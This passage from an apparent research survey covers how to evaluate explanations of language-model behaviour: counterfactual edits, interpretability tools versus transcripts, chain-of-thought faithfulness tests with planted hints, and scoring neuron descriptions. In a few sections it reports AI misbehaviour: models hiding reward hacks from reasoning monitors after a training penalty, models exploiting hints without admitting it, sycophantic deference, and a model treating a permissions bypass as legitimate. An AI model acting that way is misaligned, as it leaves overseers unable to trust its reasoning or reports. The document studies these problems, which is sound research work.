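The measures also need to change for tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), the observer infers a set of possible outputs, and precision is the share of cases in which the model's output is in that set. An observer could always succeed by allowing nearly any output, so a case counts only if the explanation substantially narrows the possibilities. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare models' own explanations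 with attributions put into words.

### Finding test cases in ordinary conversations

Most experiments of this kind use narrow tasks, because it is hard to find inputs where a small edit changes the model's behaviour for an interesting reason. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the search. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. The model under study responds 30 times to each of 4,714 prompts, about nine tenths of which come from real conversations with chatbots.
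2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, so that a third model can count how often it occurs.
3. Opus 4.6 investigates the cause with 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
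4. A judge model grades how well the experiments support the resulting explanation, from 1 to 10. For evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues keep only investigations with an average grade of at least 8.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum, that takes two numbers, "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma traced these steps correctly but, in 26 of 30 responses, treated "max" as the upper limit. When Opus 4.6 renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

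Further edits ruled out other explanations:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Remove the surrounding script | 93% |
| Add a comment saying what "max" and "min" do | 73% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

The surrounding script makes little difference. Neither name causes many errors alone, but together they lead the model to infer a range instead of following the arithmetic, even when a comment explains the arithmetic.

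Karvonen and colleagues score predictions against the measured results of the experiments, not against the written explanations, because a language model produced those and many are probably incomplete. Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 points and as false if the shift was at most 15. They leave out edits with effects in between, so random variation is unlikely to decide whether a claim is true. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought those edits worth trying.

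Three filters then remove poor test cases. For Gemma, the investigations produced 4,433 claims. Removing claims with only a vague mechanism and balancing true and false claims left 1,637. Another model then repeated the edits from their written descriptions, and 1,433 gave the same result. Excluding edits that changed more than one thing left 1,294 claims.

### Comparing interpretability tools with the transcript

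Karvonen and colleagues gave each claim to Claude Opus 4.8 along with the original conversation, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, Opus could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. They tested three kinds of tool. Activation oracles answer questions about activations, natural language autoencoders describe them in prose, and sparse autoencoders list active features with labels. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide some behaviour and investigators try to discover it.

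They scored the probabilities by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also repeated the experiment with two other companies' models making the predictions:

| What the predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
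| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse.

With the natural language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Overall, accuracy fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%. The tool made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which helps when the claim is false and hurts when it is true. The other two tools also made Opus more likely to predict no effect.

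The result held across many variations. With different numbers of tool calls, or of positions at which Opus could read activations, the AUROC differed from that of the transcript alone by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. There was also no uplift when Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, or when they repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or on all 4,433 unfiltered claims for Gemma.

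### Why the readings did not help

To predict the effect of an edit, Opus has to determine whether some feature of the prompt caused the behaviour. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found only 3 claims (0.6%) for which a description stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Reading every position in the transcript, instead of just those Opus had chosen, raised this only to 1.2%.

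Weaker clues were common, but they appeared for false claims too. The descriptions contained at least one clue in favour of the claim for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Using the clues alone to predict which claims were true gave an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so almost all the useful information in the clues was already in the transcript.

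Sometimes a description was misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But the descriptions of its activations referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus lowered its probability that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32, although the change stopped Gemma from looking up xqc.

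In other cases the tools helped. Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot write text, for building a chatbot. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can write text from those that can't, so Opus correctly concluded that reminding Gemma that a chatbot has to reply in natural language would not change its recommendation. Such successes were about as common as the failures.

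Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools do better in auditing games because the training that creates a hidden behaviour also leaves unusual concepts in the activations. If a model has been trained to conceal a word, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. This strategy fails when the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, like the names "max" and "min".

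Karvonen and colleagues took the four behaviours whose causes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found using natural language autoencoders, and described each one to two older Claude models. Both models had finished training before the cases were published. In every case, each model named the cause within its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This weakens the objection that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, not to choose between them. However, somebody had already noticed the behaviours and thought them worth investigating before they were described to the Claude models.

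### Training models to predict themselves

The same experiments can also provide training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own responses, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After each conversation, the model had to predict whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Opus 4.6 had investigated Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so its improvement cannot come from copying a stronger model.

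Both models became much better at predicting their behaviour in new conversations, including simulated ones from a different source. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, which read the same transcripts without special training. On the unfiltered claims, they scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher than Opus.

The training also improved accuracy on a task it did not cover, in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt and ask whether removing it would change the answer. When the hint was the user's opinion, Qwen3-8B always said "yes" before training, and so was right half the time. Training raised its accuracy to about 87%, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8. When the hint was a suggested answer to an exam question, training raised accuracy from 50% to about 65%, but Opus reached 83%.

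Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour equally well when the roles were reversed. Each model seems to have learned general patterns in the other's behaviour, which any outsider could learn from the same examples, so the models' ability to predict themselves doesn't mean that they had learned to observe their own workings.

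Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but made strong observers' predictions worse, because the explanations confidently described effects that often did not occur. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with the finding by Harry Mayne and colleagues (2026) that models' explanations of their own decisions help observers. Those decisions were classifications of structured data, which may be easier to explain than odd behaviour in a long conversation.

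### Where prediction and explanation come apart

A false explanation can predict outputs as well as a true one. Claude claims that it adds by carrying the 1, but Anthropic found that it uses parallel paths. An observer who believes either explanation will correctly predict Claude's answer to every sum it gets right. The two observers might differ only in the mistakes they expect, so a test on easy sums cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

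A true explanation can also be useless for prediction, and Chen and colleagues note that this is the case for a network's raw weights. Even a readable explanation helps little when observers already predict well. An explanation with low uplift therefore added little for this observer on these inputs, but it may still be true.

Correlations cause the opposite problem, because they can make a wrong explanation predict well. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning switched on, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was at the top of the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum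 version of the study, suggested that most such lists in the training data start with the best show. If ordinary lists do too, the explanation "it picks the most famous show" would predict the model's choices well until someone changed the order. Edited inputs can show that such an explanation is wrong only if they separate the true cause from whatever usually accompanies it.

A more basic limitation of the criterion is that anyone who can run the experiment doesn't need to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and describe their evaluation as a proxy for cases where nobody can run a clean experiment. They had to forbid the tools from changing the prompt or the activations, because such changes would have come close to running the experiment. It is also unclear how well any predictor could do, because some effects may be impossible to foresee.

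One of the researchers argues in the forum version that interpretability should be most useful where experiments on prompts are hardest. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects a test. To check this with prompts, researchers would need a scenario in which the model believes it has a real chance to do serious harm, which is very hard to construct. He still counts the result as evidence against the tools, because he had thought they might help on this evaluation.

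Anthropic uses such tools in the reports it publishes with new models, for example to support the statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues note that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it considered the bypass illegitimate, which is a claim about changed circumstances. They recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" until an experiment confirms them, and stating which conclusions someone could have reached from the transcript alone.

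### Predicting failures on unfamiliar inputs

Knowing a model's mechanism should be most useful when inputs differ from those researchers have already tested. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) examined whether this knowledge helps predict when a model will be wrong. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the Mary and John task.

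In their account of that task, the model works out whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence, and then writes the name in that position. They use this to check a new sentence as follows:

1. On ordinary sentences, find the part of the activations that represents the position of the correct name.
2. Run the model on the new sentence and record this part.
3. Copy it into the model's activations for several other sentences that the model answers correctly.
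4. Count how often the model then writes the name in the position that the new sentence calls for.

If the copied activations usually produce the expected name, the mechanism is working on the new sentence, and the method predicts that the model's answer there is correct.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the names with names from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Their method distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, a common measure of confidence, scored only 0.767. Across ten such changes to the five tasks, their method did best on eight.

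The advantage depends on how well researchers understand the mechanism. On ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, where Huang and colleagues knew only part of the mechanism, confidence scored 0.810 and their method scored 0.785. Confidence also did better on longer prompts in an instruction-following task, where it scored 0.931 and their method scored 0.860.

They also found activations in early layers that had strong causal effects but hardly predicted whether the answer was right. Changing these activations changed the output as expected. However, the model probably computes them correctly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake, so they can be part of the mechanism without being much use for predicting which answers will be wrong.

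These results are compatible with those of Karvonen and colleagues. Huang and colleagues could intervene on the model, and on some tasks they knew the mechanism in advance. They compared their method with confidence scores and with classifiers trained on activations, but not with a strong model reading the text. Such a model could solve the Mary and John task itself and check the answer, so their experiments do not show whether knowing the mechanism improves predictions over reading the transcript.

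*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved, and must predict whether it will also solve altered versions. These predictions are harder to mark because each altered version needs its own correct answer. Mathematicians have therefore written each solution as a short program, which computes the new answer when the organisers change numbers in the problem, such as the side lengths of a triangle. In the organisers' first trial, on an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier that used the model's activations was right in 58% of cases (±7.5), where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used the model's confidence during its reasoning was right in 69% (±10).

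## Checking a model's own account of its reasons

A language model can write a chain of thought before it answers, or it can answer first and explain afterwards. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model generates each new word using the words it has already written, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced it. But a chain of thought can also be a justification for an answer that something else has already determined.

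Both kinds of reasons need their own test because the model that gives the answer also writes them, whereas an attribution comes from a procedure that an outsider runs on the model. Stated reasons are usually plausible whether or not they are faithful, so reading them closely reveals little, and asking the model whether they are true only produces more text of the same kind. Researchers therefore create cases in which they know one cause of the answer in advance.

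### Planting a hint

The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and ask again.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of these come with reasons that mention the hint.

mention rate = changed answers whose reasons mention the hint / all answers that changed to the hinted option

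Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, using a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. In some prompts, the correct answer to each worked example was always in the same position. In others, the user suggested an answer. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned them.

In April 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to write long chains of thought. It used six types of hint:

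| Hint | How it points to an answer |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A person with apparent authority suggests it |
| Consistency | The prompt presents it as the model's own earlier answer |
| Visual pattern | A symbol or sequence marks it |
| Metadata | It appears in data attached to the question |
| Grader hacking | The prompt reveals how the answer will be scored |
| Unethical information | The prompt gives it as leaked or stolen information |

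*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases that counted, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain of thought is not a sign of a more honest account.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found mention rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Anthropic had found for it. The two studies used different prompts and versions of the model, and a mention rate also depends on which answers an evaluator includes and what counts as a mention.

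### Which answers count

Suppose we ask a model 1,000 questions with four options each, first without a hint and then with a hint that names a wrong option:

| Answer after adding the hint | Questions | Reasons mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before, and already the hinted option | 60 | 6 |
| Same as before, and not the hinted option | 640 | 84 |
| Changed to the hinted option | 240 | 60 |
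| Changed to one of the other two options | 60 | 0 |

The model mentions the hint in 150 of the 1,000 cases, or 15%. But in most of those 1,000 cases the hint did not influence the answer, and many of the mentions may come from reasoning that rejects it. Among the 300 answers that match the hint, the model mentions it in 66, or 22%. The model also gave 60 of those 300 answers when there was no hint. The usual denominator excludes them, which leaves 60 mentions in 240 answers, or 25%.

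Some of the 240 changes may have nothing to do with the hint, since an unsure model can change its answer when anything in the prompt changes. The last row can be used to estimate how many. If 60 answers moved to the two options that nobody recommended, an average of 30 each, then about 30 probably moved to the hinted option by chance as well, which leaves about 210 changes due to the hint. If none of the explanations for those 30 chance changes mentioned the hint, the corrected rate is 60/210, or 29%.

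This correction assumes that chance changes are equally likely to land on each option, which is doubtful when one of them is the right answer. It also becomes unstable when a hint has little effect. If only 45 answers had changed to the hinted option, 12 of them with a mention of the hint, subtracting the same 30 would raise the rate from 27% to 80%.

Other studies are designed to reduce the problem. Young turned off random sampling, although a model may still react to irrelevant changes in wording. Karvonen and colleagues compared how often a behaviour occurred in 30 responses to each version of a prompt, which separates a real effect from chance more reliably than comparing one response to each.

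The overall mention rate also depends on the mix of hints. In Young's pooled results, unethical information changed 3,232 answers, but an appeal to consistency changed only 650. The pooled mention rate is 69.7%, but it falls to about 63% when each type of hint gets equal weight, because the models mentioned the consistency hint least often.

### What counts as a mention

A model might write "the professor suggests B, but I will work it out myself" and then argue for B. This explanation mentions the hint but does not give it as a reason for choosing B.

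Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of judging the same 10,276 changed answers. The first searched for 38 word patterns. The second passed cases with no match to a panel of three language models. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

| Cases | Word patterns | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
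|---|---|---|---|
| All hints | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Sycophancy | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Grader hacking | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all hints | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet judged that they treated the professor's opinion as a reason in only about half the cases. The ranking of models also depends on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 according to the patterns and panel, but seventh according to Sonnet. None of these judges is certain to be right, so comparing two models means little unless the same judge scored both.

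It also matters where the evaluator looks. Many models write a long chain of thought that users may never see, followed by a short visible answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model chose the hinted option:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
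| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers contained any of the keywords, although 93% of its chains of thought did. A reader who sees only the visible answers would miss most of the influence. But the keywords included ordinary terms such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are likely to appear in thousands of words of reasoning even if the model never discusses the hint. The 55.4% figure may therefore be too high.

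### Training models to admit an influence

Developers could train models that leave out hints to mention them. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) show a second model the hinted question and the first model's chain of thought and answer, then ask it to predict what the first model would answer without the hint. They reward chains of thought that lead to a correct prediction. When a chain of thought misleads the predictor, the first model rewrites it, and training favours a successful rewrite over the original.

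A model could get a perfect mention rate by always claiming that the hint had swayed it. Hase and Potts therefore use a score that also penalises false confessions:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A model whose explanations always mention the hint as a reason scores 0, because the second share is 0. The questions have only two options, so a hint can change an answer only towards the hinted option or away from it.

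Training raised this score by about 35 points. For questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last doughnut was morally unacceptable and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model called the act minor and agreed with her. Afterwards, it still answered "no", but first wrote that the act was inconsiderate, that it would normally answer "yes", and that it would change its answer to match her view. The method rewards the model for reporting its deference, whether or not it stops deferring.

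Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes to questions, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance, but the improvement was only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, a predictor that saw only the original answer also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict without its reasons becoming more informative.

The 35 and the 2 are on different scales, since the 2 is plain accuracy, and the predictor was already right in roughly three quarters of the general cases. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues reasonably take the contrast as a sign that results with planted hints may overstate how well a method works in general. The training didn't even carry over to all planted hints. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B, its score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against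 an option, such as a note marking it "INCORRECT".

Hints that lead to the wrong answer may also be unusually easy for a model to report. Young cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Testing reasons without a planted hint

Some stated reasons are specific enough to check directly. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, studied a task in which a model decides whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed in two shops' catalogues. They asked three language models to explain their decisions on ten data sets, either by scoring how much each part of the records mattered or by proposing a change that would reverse the decision. An evaluator can make the proposed change, run the model again and see whether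 the decision reverses.

The explanations were often unstable, varying with the wording of the prompt, and only weakly faithful. The parts that the models scored as important also agreed poorly with the changes that mattered. Methods that run the model on many altered records were much more trustworthy but needed too much computation for routine use on large models. Teofili and colleagues' method, Ellmer, uses the model's explanation to decide which alterations to try first. It achieved similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation. Even a poor explanation can therefore provide useful hypotheses to test.

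### Fewer admissions without better conduct

Training can also push mentions down. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut of this kind, or reward hack, earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

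| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring the model for talk of shortcuts would have seen a large improvement, even though its solutions showed more signs of hacking. If the 26% rise means 126 hacks for every 100 at the start, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

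Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. This suggests the penalty caused the fall, although the affected run was small and not part of any production model.

Anthropic's 2025 study had found a related gap without any such penalty. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. To know whether a model has stopped taking shortcuts, a developer therefore has to examine its solutions as well as its reasoning.

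### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any readable summary has to leave most of it out. A chain of thought could fail to mention the professor and still accurately describe how the model compared the options.

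One study tested three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. By the hint test, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful. The study then replaced each unfaithful chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. However, a one-sided argument prompted by the hint would also pass this second test, which shows only that the text affected the answer.

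Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. If *n* responses choose the hinted option and *c* of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses mentions it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 2 of 20 responses mention the hint, this chance is 10% for one response and 76% for ten. With the professor's hint, Gemma came close to 90% at 16 responses, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra responses made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for Gemma as evidence that it often omits the hint through selective reporting. That may be right, but a user normally reads one response, and the chance that this one mentions the hint is unchanged.

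The natural reply to the objection is that the reader is misled either way. Someone who reads a careful argument for B that doesn't mention the professor will expect the model to answer B without the professor's hint too, but in these cases it gave a different answer. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so if the change wasn't due to chance, the hint explains why the model chose B rather than its earlier answer. An account that answers that question has to mention the hint, even if it leaves out thousands of other causes.

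Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false, and they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. The professor's opinion slants the argument, which then leads the model to B. The written steps helped produce the answer, but the reader cannot tell from them that the model would have argued for a different option without the professor's opinion.

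## Scoring descriptions of neurons and features

Language models also write most descriptions of a network's internal units. Usually, a different model is given texts that activate a unit and proposes a phrase for what the texts have in common. The phrase can easily be wrong. For example, GPT-2 small's "cryptographic keys" feature was also active on sentences about ordinary keys.

A unit can be a neuron, which is a hidden unit in a layer's feed-forward network, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Each has one activation per token, so an evaluator can treat a unit's description as a prediction of which tokens will activate it, and how strongly.

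### From activating texts to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the process at the research group EleutherAI. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text, in this case 10 million tokens, and record the activations of every unit.
2. Show a language model 40 short excerpts that activate a unit, with the activating words marked, and ask for a description.
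3. Give the description to a scoring model and test how well it predicts the unit's activations on other texts.

The texts in the last step need to be new, because a description may fit the 40 excerpts by coincidence.

The approach goes back to 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. They scored the descriptions by simulation. GPT-4 read a description and a text, and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

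simulation score = average of [(actual − mean actual) × (predicted − mean predicted)] / (standard deviation of actual × standard deviation of predicted)

A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated predictions give about 0. Suppose that a neuron responds to the word "dog" in "Her guide dog waited", and that two descriptions lead to different predictions:

| Token | Actual activation | Prediction A | Prediction B |
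|---|---|---|---|
| Her | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| guide | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| dog | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| waited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation score | – | 0.58 | 1 |

Prediction B gets the maximum score even though it is half the true value, because correlation ignores scale. Prediction A identifies the right phrase but loses nearly half the score because it spreads the activation over two words.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on only a few texts per unit, including many of the texts that activate the unit most strongly. Paulo and colleagues object that this mostly ignores texts on which the unit is inactive. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a good description mainly has to separate the few texts that activate the feature from all the others.

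### Five other tests

Paulo and colleagues introduced five alternatives:

| Test | What the scoring model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks out the texts that activate the unit | Share of texts it classifies correctly |
| Fuzzing | Reads texts with some words marked, and judges whether those words activate the unit | Share of markings it judges correctly |
| Surprisal | Reads each text after the description, and again after a dummy description | Whether the description makes activating texts less surprising than other texts |
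| Embedding | Turns the description and the texts into lists of numbers and compares them | Whether activating texts are more similar to the description |
| Intervention | Reads what the model writes while researchers alter the unit | Whether the altered text makes the description more probable |

Detection tests whether a description identifies the right texts, and fuzzing tests whether it identifies the right words. One feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B had the description "verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the feature responds to words like "is". But nearly every text contains such verbs, so the description barely helped the scoring model choose between whole texts, and it scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing.

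Another feature responds to parts of web addresses. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Most of the wrong markings in the fuzzing test were on words outside web addresses, so they were easy to reject. In simulation, the scoring model had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature, but the description did not specify them.

To compare the tests with human judgement, people used a four-point scale to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts. The costs below are for scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, at 2024 prices. All except the embedding cost are based on using Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model.

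| Test | Cost | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores therefore match human judgments slightly better than simulation scores do, at a fifth of the cost or less. This is only weak evidence that fuzzing is the better test, because someone who judges whether a description fits a text that activates the feature won't notice if it also fits many texts that don't activate it.

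In one set of experiments, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Descriptions assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both, so a typical description scored about halfway between guessing and perfect.

The scores also depend on which excerpts the describing model is given. For a feature related to the word "buffer", excerpts with the strongest activations led to a description about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Excerpts from the whole range of activations led to a broader description that included "buff" and "Buffy", which scored 0.93. For a feature related to food, using the whole range lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.54. The whole range was better on average, an advantage that a test using only the strongest activations would have missed.

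### Texts that almost activate the unit

The texts on which a unit is inactive play the same role as foils. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about guide dogs, and its description is "dogs". A scoring model that follows the description exactly would get these detection scores:

| Description | 10 activating texts and 10 random texts | 10 activating texts and 10 about pet dogs |
|---|---|---|
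| dogs | 100% | 50% |
| guide dogs | 100% | 100% |

None of the random texts mentions a dog, so "dogs" separates the two groups perfectly. In the second test, the description fits all 20 texts, so the scoring model wrongly predicts that the feature activates on the 10 about pet dogs. These 10 are near-miss negatives, texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. The evaluator has to run the model to confirm that the feature stays inactive on them.

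Paulo and colleagues used random negatives in their main experiments. They acknowledge that a random text rarely contains the word that activates the feature, so it cannot show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in some contexts. They suggest looking for near misses among texts that activate similar features, and they cite work in which many descriptions failed to distinguish a feature from its closest neighbours.

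Evaluators need a varied sample of activating texts to detect descriptions that are too narrow, because near misses do not expose them. If a feature responds to all dogs but its description is "guide dogs", the sample needs to include texts about pet dogs.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give an example in which both kinds of error appear. A neuron responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They compare three measures:

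- Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description.
- Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
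| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision. "Pet" scores higher than both only on IoU. Perhaps the most common check has been to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall.

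They turned the example into two sanity checks for measures. The missing-labels test makes a correct description too specific by randomly removing half of the inputs it covers, and the extra-labels test makes the description too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of the 18 measures they tested, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of the strongest activations and random inputs, which is how most researchers had computed simulation scores.

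AUROC, which Paulo and colleagues use for surprisal and embedding scoring, also failed. The reason is easiest to see with a rare feature. Suppose a feature activates only on texts that mention guide dogs, which make up 100 texts in a million, and another 9,900 texts mention only other dogs. The description "dogs" covers all 100 activating texts and wrongly covers 9,900 of the 999,900 others, or about 1%. For a yes/no prediction, AUROC is the average of the shares classified correctly in the two groups, which is (100% + 99%) / 2, or 99.5%. IoU is 100 / 10,000, or 1%.

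Oikarinen and colleagues describe their two checks as necessary but not sufficient. A measure can pass both and still give a misleading score if the test data contain no near misses. The checks also apply only to descriptions of what activates a unit.

### What activates a unit and what the unit does

A neuron affects the rest of the network by adding a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. An input-side description covers what activates the neuron, and an output-side description covers how the neuron changes what the model writes. Suppose a neuron responds to guide dogs and makes the word "blind" more likely. "Guide dogs" would pass a detection test but might fail an intervention test, while "makes the model write about blindness" might do the opposite.

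Jing Huang and colleagues examined this gap in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Paulo and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the existing scores did not accurately measure how well a description predicts the effect of intervening on a neuron.

Intervention scoring is meant to measure this directly. The model continues a prompt once normally and once while researchers alter the feature. A scoring model then estimates how probable the description is in light of each text:

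intervention score = average log P(description, given the altered text) − average log P(description, given the normal text)

A very strong intervention can make a model produce the same output for any prompt, and that effect is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by a similar amount.

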